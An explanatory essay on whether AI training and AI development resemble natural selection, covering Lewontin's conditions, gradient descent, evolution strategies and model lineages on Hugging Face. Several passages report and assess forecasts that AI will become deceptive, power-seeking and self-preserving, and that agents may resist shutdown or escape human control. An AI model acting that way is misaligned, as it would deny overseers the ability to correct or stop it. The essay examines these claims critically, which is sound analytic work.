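# Comparing AI development with natural selection to predict AI's long-run effects

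## Natural selection, AI training and the comparisons drawn between them

Natural selection is change in a population caused by heritable differences that affect how many copies or offspring its members leave. Charles Darwin set out the idea in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) to explain how living things come to suit their surroundings. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers now also use it to forecast what artificial intelligence will become. Some of them compare evolution with the training of a single AI model. Others apply the idea to competition between AI companies, to programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, or to the whole history of life on Earth, with AI as its latest stage. These processes are different, so evidence about one may be weak evidence about another.

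### Natural selection and breeding

The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ in form, function or behaviour.
2. Differences in fitness: variants survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness here means how many copies or descendants a variant leaves relative to others.
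3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in fitness, so that the descendants of prolific parents tend to be prolific too.

As long as all three hold, the population will change. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process.

Lewontin's simplest case is a flask with two strains of bacteria and more food than they can use. Suppose the strains start out equal in number, one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, and daughter cells divide at the same rate as their mother. After ten hours, the faster strain has doubled 30 times and the slower one 20 times, so the faster outnumbers the slower by about a thousand to one, without any fighting or shortage. If the division rate were not inherited, so that the daughters of a fast cell were no faster than average, the proportions would stay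 roughly the same.

The conditions for natural selection do not include genes, or even life. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues gave RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, an enzyme and the raw materials for copying. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and one resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. A variant's fitness therefore depends on its environment. An AI system's environment includes the people who test it, buy it and switch it off.

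Lewontin argued that the same three principles could apply to anything from molecules to ecosystems, and that inheritance could be cultural as well as genetic. The principles are therefore general enough to apply to software. But he also complained that biologists had almost no direct evidence for most of the selection they claimed to see above or below the level of the individual organism. The principles give a reason to look for natural selection in AI, but they don't show that it is happening. A population that satisfies them will change, but the direction depends on what does the selecting.

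A breeder's animals vary, inherit their parents' traits and leave different numbers of young, so they meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wild animals do, but a person decides which of them reproduce. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) takes this control of reproduction as the mark of domestication and treats it as a matter of degree. House cats, for example, are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Breeding produces the traits the breeder selects for, and those may not be safe. Many dog breeds are meek because for generations people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, but other breeds are vicious because their owners wanted fighting dogs.

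Selection is uncontrolled when no person decides what reproduces. Writers on AI call this by several names, including "blind selection" and "going feral", the term for domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what reproduces, from uncontrolled "ecosystem" scenarios. It defines evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

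### How developers make a large model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network, meaning a long series of calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish.

The first stage of training is pretraining. A training program feeds the network passages from an enormous body of text. At each point in a passage the network assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The program compares these probabilities with the word that does come next and computes an error, which is large if the network thought the true word unlikely. It then works out, for every weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. This list of rates of change is the gradient. Gradient descent moves all the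 weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error:

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient of the error)

The program repeats this with fresh text for weeks or months.

Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand. In *The God Test*, the journalist Wright (2026) illustrates this with the meanings of words. A trained model represents each word as a string of thousands of numbers, which works like a position on a map with thousands of dimensions. "Shoe" is closer to "boot" on this map than to "tree". Engineers designed the network and decided to represent words as strings of numbers, but they did not choose the positions or supply definitions. Wright concludes that language models "take shape by a kind of natural selection", a claim that depends on how closely gradient descent resembles the process Lewontin described.

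Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers add reinforcement learning to get one that answers questions, writes working software or declines dangerous requests. The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt gets a score from people, from a second model that imitates people's ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In each stage, the score that training pushes the model to improve is its training objective.

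Before releasing a model, developers usually run trials with different data, network designs and settings, save snapshots during training, and compare the candidates on standard tests known as benchmarks. They drop most of the candidates. To release the chosen model, they copy its file of weights onto many machines in data centres or publish it for anyone to download. The copies are identical, and ordinary use doesn't change the weights. People can give the copies different instructions or tools, and those who have the file can train it further. Owners run more copies of a popular model and eventually retire an unpopular one. Developers usually start work on a successor from the same code, data and know-how, and sometimes from the old model's weights or output.

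### Four places where people see evolution

Talk of AI "evolving" may refer to almost any part of this story. The table separates four levels.

| Level | What varies | What passes on | What selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustments inside one training run | The weights, from one step to the next | The weights as the last step left them | The training objective, by way of gradient descent |
| A developer's choice among versions | Trial models, snapshots, instructions, agent programs | Weights, code, data and methods that the next version reuses | Benchmarks, safety tests and the developer's judgement |
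| Competition between products and firms | Products, prices and company practices | Designs and know-how, including what firms copy from rivals | Customers, investors, regulators and armed forces |
| Programs that copy themselves | Copies that differ through error or rewriting | The code or weights that each copy carries | Access to computing power, and survival of attempts at deletion |

A training run usually changes one model step by step, rather than selecting among rival models that reproduce at different rates. People who call training a form of evolution therefore have to explain what the population is.

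A developer's choice among versions is much closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. As Boudry and Friederich point out, people decided what to build and release after GPT-4; it did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Some developers now automate part of this selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and repair software. It picks one, has a language model write a changed version, and tests the result. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), still counts this as breeding. People chose the coding benchmarks, and success on them largely determines which agents are used to produce new ones.

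Competition between firms is harder to classify. Products form lineages, with each release descending from earlier ones, and customers' choices determine which lines survive. But a company can also copy a good idea from a competitor, so traits pass between lineages as well as down them. Writers also disagree about who does the selecting. The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will force companies and militaries to adopt whatever works best, whether or not they like its other traits. Boudry sees a market with many selectors as still a form of breeding, comparing it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and animals with no central plan.

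The clearest example involving self-copying programs is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs replicate and compete for memory and processing time without a person choosing among them. Parasites and arms races appeared there, though the programs stayed inside the simulation. Computer viruses copy themselves in the outside world, but copying alone meets only one of Lewontin's conditions, heredity. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because their copies do not vary.

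The levels need to be considered separately because selection at one can oppose selection at another. Lewontin gave the example of a red mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*. Inside a cell that contains both normal and abnormal versions of a certain component, the abnormal version multiplies at the expense of the normal one, but a mould with only the abnormal version dies. Selection inside the cell therefore favours the mutant while selection among moulds works against it, and observing either level alone would give the wrong forecast. Similarly, Müller and colleagues write, in a passage Boudry quotes, that a firm may select its AI models for docility while the platforms that use them select for engagement or for the ability to get past filters.

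### The predictions

The idea that machines evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's book. Samuel Butler read the book soon after he arrived in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest forms of "mechanical life". He predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", with people in the position of the horse and the dog. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a society that has destroyed most of its machines for fear of this outcome. Boudry and Friederich, who cite the letter, object that many early forecasts of this sort treated evolution as progress towards perfection, with machines as the next step. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection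 do not require such progress.

Today's forecasts require more care, partly because they draw on different rows of the table. Hendrycks predicts that AIs will be selfish, with agents that deceive, seek power and protect themselves spreading at the expense of those that do not. This forecast concerns competition between firms and, later, systems that make their own successors.

A separate prediction, made by some forecasters, is that training will leave AI systems with goals that differ from the training objective. They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favored traits that led people to leave more descendants, yet people want many other things and often choose to have few children or none. This comparison is between natural selection and a training run, so it does not require AI systems to compete or reproduce.

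Others argue that competition will decide the far future, because whatever is best at lasting and expanding will end up controlling it, regardless of what anybody wanted. They extend the reasoning about firms and self-copying programs over centuries or longer, so they assume that no government, agreement or dominant power ever ends the competition.

Some writers also see AI as a threshold in the history of life. Wright places it among the major thresholds in the history of the planet. Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be a major transition, an event in evolution in which a new kind of reproducing individual or a new way of passing on information appears. Such a threshold could turn out well or badly for people, so the claim does not by itself support the prediction that AI will be selfish.

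One can accept some of these forecasts and reject others. Boudry agrees that AI systems which reproduced without human control could evolve selfish traits, but denies that today's AI industry is producing them. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say they think the danger is closer. They add that breeding can also go wrong, because testers who can judge a complex system only by its behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures. A forecast can also be right even if the evolutionary argument for it is wrong. Many researchers expect advanced AI to protect itself and gather resources because doing so helps with almost any goal. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, does not rely on natural selection, so refuting Hendrycks would not weaken it.

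### What an argument from analogy has to show

All of these predictions rest at least partly on analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such an argument. If a source resembles a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, then the target probably, or at least plausibly, has that feature too. Here the source is living things, the target is AI, and the further feature could be selfishness.

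The similarities that support the argument are those that produce the predicted result, or at least reliably go with it. Many others have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three requirements in 1966. The two things must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally connected with the feature that the argument carries over. The target must not be known to lack anything essential to that causal connection. The encyclopedia describes these requirements as sound in spirit but somewhat too strict, because a reliable correlation can sometimes be enough when no cause is known. It presents Paul Bartha's 2010 version as better. In that version, the source must show a clear connection between the known similarities and the predicted one, and there must be no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding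 in the target.

Two inferences from the Earth to other bodies in the solar system illustrate this standard. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth the rising sun lights mountain tops before it reaches the valleys, so he concluded that the moon has mountains, and he estimated their height. The moon differs from the Earth in many ways, but Galileo's argument depends only on light and shadow working the same way on both. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned that other planets might be inhabited, since they too orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid listed more similarities than Galileo did, but his argument is far weaker because he had no account of how those features produce life, or of what else life might need.

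The forecast of selfish AI has to meet the same standard. Suppose that AI systems do vary, inherit traits and differ in fitness. Wolves and spaniels both meet those three conditions, so the conditions cannot be what makes an animal look after itself at others' expense. A forecaster who has shown only that AI meets them is in Reid's position. The forecaster still has to show that the pressures which reward selfishness in wild animals also act on AI, and that human control over what gets copied does not cancel them.

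An analogy must be stronger to make a conclusion probable than to show that an idea deserves investigation. Darwin seems to have used his analogy between domestic breeding and natural selection for the more modest purpose. In an 1860 letter he wrote that it made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that the real test was whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts, though some scholars read his reasoning differently. Similarly, a forecaster who says that AI might evolve dangerous traits, and that someone should check, can rely on a much weaker analogy than one who says that AI will evolve them.

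A reader can ask the following questions about a forecast of this kind. They are best asked in order, because a bad answer to an early question often makes the later ones pointless.

1. Which process does the forecast compare with evolution: a training run, a developer's choice among versions, competition between firms, or programs that copy themselves?
2. Does that process meet Lewontin's conditions? What is the population, and what do its members inherit?
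3. Who or what decides which variants reproduce?
4. What produces the predicted result in living things, and is the same cause at work in AI, with nothing known to block it?
5. If the prediction holds, how large are the consequences? A trait that spreads through one generation of products is a long way from a turning point, a period whose events change the long-run future far more than those of other periods, and further still from a new stage in the history of life.

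## Checking whether training a model is a kind of natural selection

Wright's claim that language models "take shape by a kind of natural selection" is about a single training run, not about competition between products. He argues that children learn the local language quickly because natural selection gave them inborn mental equipment for language, including some way of representing what words mean. An untrained model has none of this equipment, so training must supply it as well as the language. Wright therefore thinks training compresses "large stretches of human evolution" into a few months. In *The God We Deserve*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he called training "at least as much a process of natural selection, of evolution, as of learning". He also hedged, saying that models recapitulate evolution "in a certain vague sense".

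Wright infers from this that if training has reproduced one brain function that nobody designed into the machine, it may reproduce others, and he sees none that is clearly out of reach. He means that a network can develop a structure that does the same job as one in the brain, whether or not it works the same way. One of his examples is a 1986 experiment in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a network of ninety artificial neurons information from family trees and tasks about them. Nobody told the network about gender, but Hinton found that it had learned to distinguish "niece" and "sister" from "nephew" and "brother". Wright told Fortune (2026) that such a network will "kind of reverse engineer the human mind", and added that he hadn't heard many AI researchers put it that way.

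### One step of training and one generation of selection

The comparison has real support in mathematics. In symbols, the gradient descent step for a single weight *w* is

new w = w − η∇L

where L is the error, ∇L is its gradient, or slope, and η is the step size. In the 1970s the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande published a similar equation for the average value of a trait, such as body length, in a population:

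Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

Here Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. G is the heritable variance, which measures how much members of the population differ in ways that their offspring inherit. W̄ is the population's average fitness, and ∇ln W̄ is the slope of its logarithm, which measures the proportional change in average fitness per unit increase in the average trait.

Suppose a model has a single weight, its error is L = (w − 3)², and training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The slope of the error is 2(w − 3), which is −6 at the start. So

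new w = 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6

and the weight has moved 0.6 towards its best value, 3.

Now take a population whose members vary around an average trait of 0, in a bell curve with variance 0.1, all of it heritable. An individual with trait *z* has fitness exp(−(z − 3)²), so those nearest 3 leave the most offspring. The logarithm of this fitness is −(z − 3)², which is the model's error with the sign reversed. Averaging fitness over the bell curve gives ln W̄ = −(z̄ − 3)²/1.2 plus a constant, where 1.2 is one plus twice the variance. The slope at z̄ = 0 is 6/1.2 = 5, so

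Δz̄ = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The population's average trait moves slightly less than the weight because the population's members are spread out, which flattens the slope. If the variance and the step size are both 0.01 instead, the two move almost the same amount, 0.06 for the weight and 0.059 for the average trait.

The two multipliers differ, though, because the step size is a setting and heritable variance is a property of a population. Selection reduces that variance. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, the variance in the example falls from 0.1 to about 0.083 after one generation. A population with no variance doesn't change under selection, so new mutations have to replace the variance that selection removes. A training run, however, needs no variation among models to take its next step.

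Some theorists have turned the likeness into formal results. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent". He proves that stochastic gradient descent, the usual form, which estimates the slope from a random batch of data, can faithfully simulate an evolving asexual population if random noise is added to represent genetic drift, the element of chance in who reproduces. If the population's variance stays constant, this noise must match the variance that new mutations supply. Adam, a leading version of gradient descent, fits only after Grimmer alters the part that carries momentum from one step to the next. The training methods that developers use are therefore similar to a simulation of evolution, but they need changes to become one.

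*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) goes further by deriving a single formula that covers natural selection, gradient descent, Adam, Bayesian updating (the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence) and Newton's method (which uses the curvature of a function to find its highest or lowest point). Frank, an evolutionary biologist, starts from the Price equation, an identity that splits any change in a population's average into the part that comes from some members leaving more copies than others and the part that comes from changes in the members themselves. In the formula he derives from it, change equals a force (usually a slope) multiplied by a scaling factor (in biology, the heritable variance), plus terms for bias and noise. As the members of a population cluster more tightly around their average,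 the formula turns into the update of a single set of numbers.

Frank's formula is so broad that it gives Wright's argument only limited support. Frank presents it as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. If sharing the formula made training a kind of natural selection, Newton's method would be one too. A forecast of what the process will produce depends on what the slope measures, which is reproductive success in Lande's equation and accuracy at predicting text in pretraining.

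### Random mutations instead of a gradient

Random mutation can also do gradient descent's job directly. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, took one neural network and repeated a simple procedure:

1. Measure the network's error.
2. Add a small random number to every weight.
3. Keep the change if the error has not risen. Otherwise restore the old weights.

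The procedure never calculates a slope, but it discards changes that lead uphill, so the ones it keeps tend to lead downhill. Whitelam and colleagues proved that, when the mutations are very small, the average path over many runs is a form of gradient descent. The same is true of a looser version that sometimes accepts harmful mutations. Its step size is βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β measures how strictly the procedure rejects harmful ones.

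They tested the strict version on a network with 7,489 adjustable numbers that was learning to reproduce a wave-shaped curve. Ten rounds of mutation corresponded to one step of gradient descent. Individual runs varied, but the average of 100 runs was essentially the same network as gradient descent produced. The two no longer matched when the mutations were larger.

This result is stronger as evidence about learning by trial and error than about natural selection. Whitelam and colleagues point out that their procedure doesn't need a population. Grimmer adds that their rule for accepting mutations comes from statistical physics rather than population genetics. He credits Kucharavy and colleagues (2023) with a more faithful link, since they derived stochastic gradient descent as a limiting case of an established biological model of mutation.

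Evolution strategies, a family of training methods dating from the 1970s, do use a population. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied one of these methods to language models with up to 8 billion weights. In each round they made 30 variants of the current model by adding random noise to all its weights, and scored each variant's answers. They then shifted the model's weights in the direction of the noise in variants that scored above average, and away from the noise in those that scored below. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more, on far smaller networks.

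The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models, accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, raised accuracy by 17.9 and 21.4 points. One model with 3 billion weights went from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for its best reinforcement learning result.

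Abdi and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, where they later ran the same method on two models with 1 and 1.5 billion weights. The method came within three or four points of GRPO but did not show the large advantage that Qiu and colleagues had reported on Countdown. It also made the models lose more of their earlier abilities than GRPO did. The suggested cause, reported in another comparison of the two methods, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), is that evolution strategies make larger changes and spread them over more of the weights.

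*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a version of the method that uses a simpler pattern of noise to save computing power and memory. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) tested a refinement of EGGROLL in fourteen settings, on models with up to 14 billion weights. The refinement beat EGGROLL in eleven settings and did significantly worse in none.

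Kaya and Hashemi also prove that EGGROLL recovers the exact gradient when the error is quadratic, as (w − 3)² is. The one-weight example gives a sense of why, and shows how comparing mutants can measure a gradient. Variants at w = 0.1 and w = −0.1 have errors of 8.41 and 9.61. Dividing the difference in error, −1.2, by the difference in w, 0.2, gives −6, the same slope that calculus gave.

Evolution strategies fit Wright's description best, since they produce variants whose scores affect the next model. But that model is a blend of all 30 variants instead of descending only from the highest scorers. Engineers also choose the score, so the equivalent in animals would be breeding. The experiments also suggest that replacing gradients with mutations changes the side effects of training more than its direction, since a model scored on Countdown gets better at Countdown with either method.

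### What ordinary training lacks

Developers still make most language models with gradient descent, which fits Lewontin's conditions badly. Wright describes the process as "prediction, mutation, prediction, mutation", with helpful mutations preserved. But each version of the weights, good or bad, has exactly one successor, so no version leaves more descendants than another. The process therefore lacks differences in fitness, though it has heredity, since each version closely resembles the last.

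In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro treat the space of all possible weight settings as the population, each gradient step as a small mutation, and prediction error as the selection pressure. They want to show that language models don't refute the theory that children are born with a universal grammar, because if training is evolution, a trained model is little evidence about how a child learns. But weight settings that no computer ever holds can't leave copies, just as genomes that never existed can't. The linguists also define evolution as blind variation and environmental selection over populations across generations, and a gradient step is not blind in that sense.

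A 2026 review of Wright's book, published on the website Finite Ape, develops this last point. Natural selection can only choose among variants that already exist, whereas the gradient gives the direction of improvement before any variation occurs. The reviewer finds training closer to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which a giraffe grows a longer neck because it needs to reach higher leaves, than to Darwin's.

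Failure also yields more information in training than in natural selection. An organism that dies without young passes nothing on, but a training step that leaves a model performing badly still produces a measurement of how to correct it. This contrast can be overstated, because removing unfit individuals is what moves a population's average, but the difference in the amount of information is large. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting the race to superintelligence, estimate that natural selection added only a handful of bits per generation to the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for each of billions of weights every time it processes a batch of text. In their account, one advantage of natural selection is that it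 can change how an entire organism is built, while gradient descent adjusts numbers inside a fixed design.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference in capacity affects what kind of mind results. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and because the genome has so little room, the simplest way for evolution to produce that appearance was to make people who really were good friends. A model has room for a vast number of conversational patterns, so gradient descent can produce friendly conversation without making the model a real friend.

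Evolution also produced language among creatures that had none, whereas a language model trains on an enormous record of what people with fully evolved brains have written. Training works backwards from that record to recover some of what evolution made. When Wright compares months of training with hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, he leaves out most of what went into producing that record.

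### Abilities that nobody planned

Most of these objections don't undermine Wright's forecast about abilities, which depends on a search that can find useful structures without anyone specifying them. Gradient descent is such a search, even if it isn't natural selection. For example, Hinton's network learned the distinction between male and female relatives because it helped with the network's tasks.

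What these networks learned was not entirely surprising. Wright's other examples include networks that learn to detect edges in images, as cells in the visual cortex do. The Finite Ape review replies that engineers modelled those networks on the visual system, and that edge detectors are an efficient way to encode natural images whatever process finds them. Linguists had proposed statistical accounts of word meaning by 1950, and researchers who built on that work expected useful representations to form. The reviewer grants that nobody chose the numbers by hand, so the details were unplanned even where the general outcome was planned.

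The edge detectors also suggest that a brain and a network might converge because they face a similar problem that has a good solution. In such cases, training may well reproduce a function that evolution took ages to build. There is less reason to expect training to produce functions that would not improve the score or that leave no trace in the training data, because no gradient would lead to them. Wright's claim that no function is clearly out of reach is therefore easier to defend than the stronger claim that machines will reinvent them all.

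### Whether training rewards survival

An argument for survival drives needs something more specific. Living things protect themselves because ancestors that failed to do so left fewer descendants. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI development lacks this cause: "The system's own persistence isn't in the training objective." In his account, every mental ability in animals developed in the service of survival and reproduction, because all their ancestors lived long enough to reproduce. Training instead keeps changes to the weights that reduce error on a task, and developers keep network designs that learn efficiently and data that lead to the behaviour they want.

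Training doesn't reward a model for surviving, which undermines the analogy with natural selection. A model that predicts the next word correctly gets the same score whether its owner stores it for ten years or deletes it that evening. Drexler calls the expectation that intelligent systems will guard their own existence the "creature frame", and proposes treating AI as a resource that people can divide up, combine and run when they need it. He compares its development to the breeding of domestic animals, which people select for being useful and pleasing. He doesn't conclude that AI is safe, because systems that are very good at pleasing people could still do great harm to human judgement and independence.

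Drexler adds an important caveat about language models, which are trained on text by people who value their lives, seek power and make long-term plans. A model learns these patterns in order to predict the text, and can act them out when the context prompts it. He calls this the "mimicry channel". Yudkowsky and Soares remark that a system doesn't have to become drunk to predict what drunk people will say. Similarly, a model can write convincingly about the fear of death without having it. But a model that controls tools might resist being switched off because a character in its position would. Drexler argues that such learned patterns depend on context and are easier to change than a drive around which everything else is organised. His argument is plausible, but his essay offers no experiments to support it, and a person trying to shut the system down would face the same immediate problem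 whether the resistance came from mimicry or from such a drive.

Training can also reward survival when survival isn't an explicit goal. Suppose developers score an agent on finishing a week-long job, and a shutdown halfway through counts as failure. If the agent can influence whether it gets shut down, behaviour that keeps it running will raise its score. Drexler accepts that reinforcement learning in an interactive environment can lead to self-preserving behaviour, but he thinks the risk depends on particular design choices, which developers can change. His claim is about what emerges by default, so it becomes less reassuring if long tasks of this kind become a normal part of training.

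These routes to self-preservation don't depend on whether training counts as evolution. If Anyone Builds It's *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* sets out a separate worry, that training may build in goals its designers never intended, which doesn't depend on it either. A forecaster who expects a model to value its own survival has to point to the text it learned from, the tasks that shaped it, or selection among models outside the training run.

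## Checking whether AI systems form an evolving population

Selection outside a training run can shape AI systems only if there is a population of them that reproduce at different rates. The best-documented candidate is on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and change. A developer can fine-tune one of these models (train it further on new data) and publish the result as a new model with a recorded parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees among 1.86 million models on the site.

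One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members. Of the original's 18 children, five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantizations, copies that store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18 have children of their own, and one has many more than the other.

These models meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary, they leave different numbers of descendants, and a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so it inherits much of what made the parent worth copying. A commercial series meets the conditions less clearly, because a single line of releases is hardly a population. The conditions apply more naturally to a market of several companies' competing lines.

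An AI agent combines a model with instructions, tools and often a memory, and any of these could pass to a new agent. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five properties of a system of agents:

- whether it can create new agents on its own
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one agent to the next
- whether anything produces variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning
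- whether rewards, benchmarks or markets favour some variants
- whether the agents can reach outside computers and services

An agent that rewrites its memory during a long job is changing, but selection in Lewontin's sense requires that new agents start from such memories and that some memories reach more new agents than others.

Showing that AI systems meet the conditions for an evolving population tells us little about them, because wolves, spaniels and products in a free market all meet those conditions too. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* discusses a marginal case inside the body. A person's cells vary, pass their features to daughter cells and divide at different rates, yet selection among them has little to do with how a healthy liver works. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* makes the related point that one can always define "Darwinian" broadly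 enough to include culture, so the question is whether the label is useful.

### Degrees of resemblance to textbook evolution

In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Peter Godfrey-Smith treated resemblance to textbook natural selection as a matter of degree. He imagined a "Darwinian space" with a dimension for each feature that affects how selection works. Textbook cases cluster in one region, and marginal cases lie further away. Four of the dimensions below come from his list, which he regarded as incomplete. Boudry and Friederich add inheritance from many sources. The placements are rough judgements.

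| Dimension | Bacteria | Open-weight models that anyone can modify | A commercial model series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | Very high, with rare errors | Perfect for plain copies, lower for modified versions | Perfect for copies in use, often low between releases |
| Amount and source of variation | Plentiful, mostly from random errors | Plentiful, mostly from developers' choices | A few releases, planned by engineers |
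| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Often smooth enough for small steps | Fairly smooth for small changes to weights | Uneven, but engineers can jump |
| Source of inheritance | One parent cell, plus some genes from other cells | Usually one recorded parent, plus shared data and methods | The previous release, rivals and published research |
| Dependence of success on the variant's own features | High | Mixed | Mixed |

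Selection can build on an improvement only if offspring inherit it, so copying has to be accurate. Enzymes that copy DNA get about one letter in 100,000 wrong, but proofreading and repair correct nearly all of these mistakes. Boudry and Friederich cite a final error rate of at most one in ten billion letters per generation in organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and bacteria are similarly accurate. Computers copy a model's weights with almost no errors, so new variants arise almost entirely when someone trains or edits a model. A fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent, but a company may start its next model from random weights and reuse only code, data and know-how.

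Engineers change AI systems in ways they expect to help, whereas variation in bacteria arises whether or not it would help. Boudry and Friederich consider this guidance by intelligent agents the most important difference between AI and textbook evolution. They add that guiding selection matters even more than guiding variation. Guided variation makes a process less Darwinian, but not necessarily slower or safer. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describing the work of Müller and colleagues, notes that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

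The third dimension uses the image of a landscape, where each location is a possible variant and the height of the ground is its fitness. Small mutations lead to neighbouring locations. A population can climb a smooth slope by small improvements, but on rugged ground it may get stuck on a low peak, where every small change leads down. Small random changes to a model's weights often alter its behaviour only slightly, which helps to explain how the evolution strategies in the previous section could work with just 30 variants at a time. Engineers can also cross rugged ground by spending a year on a new design that performs worse than the old one until it is finished. *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes* proposes extending the mathematics of these landscapes to cover such advantages, including communication, collaboration and building things from separate modules.

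Inheritance from many sources does not by itself rule out natural selection among AI systems. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when innovations spread freely between AI lineages, but bacteria often acquire genes from cells that are not their parents, and antibiotic resistance still spreads among them by natural selection. Borrowing does change which unit is worth tracking. If every laboratory adopts the same training method, the method has spread very successfully, but counting the descendants of any one model would not reveal it.

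The last dimension is how much a variant's success depends on its own features rather than its circumstances. A bacterium can pass on an efficient enzyme that makes it divide quickly, but not the luck of surviving because lightning killed its neighbours. Likewise, a commercial model may gain users because its owner lowers the price or bundles it with office software, and may disappear because the owner runs out of money. These events affect how many copies exist, but they don't select for any feature of the model.

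Godfrey-Smith's list also includes how strongly members compete. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* says members must have some effect on one another's fitness, since otherwise a group is only a collection of things. A speech recogniser and an image generator on Hugging Face have little effect on each other's prospects, so the site is better described as many overlapping populations than as one population of nearly two million.

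### Separating selection from redesign

A population can also change a great deal without much selection. The Price equation, the starting point for Frank's general formula, separates the two sources of change:

Δz̄ = Cov(W, z)/W̄ + E(W Δz)/W̄

Here z is a member's trait, such as its score on a test, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average trait. W is the number of descendants a member leaves, and W̄ is the population's average of W. Δz is the difference in the trait between a member and the average of its descendants.

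The first term, Cov(W, z), measures selection. This covariance is positive if members with higher values of the trait leave more descendants. The second term measures how much the trait changes in transmission. It averages (E) the difference between descendants and their parents, giving more weight to parents with more descendants.

Suppose one model scores 40 on a test and another scores 60, for an average of 50. Developers build one successor from the first and three from the second, redesigning each to score 20 points more than its parent. The four successors score 60, 80, 80 and 80, an average of 75. If the developers had only copied the parents, the scores would have been 40, 60, 60 and 60, an average of 55. Selection therefore accounts for 5 points of the increase and redesign for the other 20.

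If each model had exactly one successor, as when a company replaces each model with a single new one, the covariance would be zero and redesign would account for the entire change. The company's tenth model may have almost nothing in common with its first, even though no released model left more descendants than another.

The division depends on the level at which one applies the equation. Applying it again to the trial models that a laboratory compares before each release would reclassify some of the 20 points as selection. But that selection happens inside the laboratory, using tests its staff chose.

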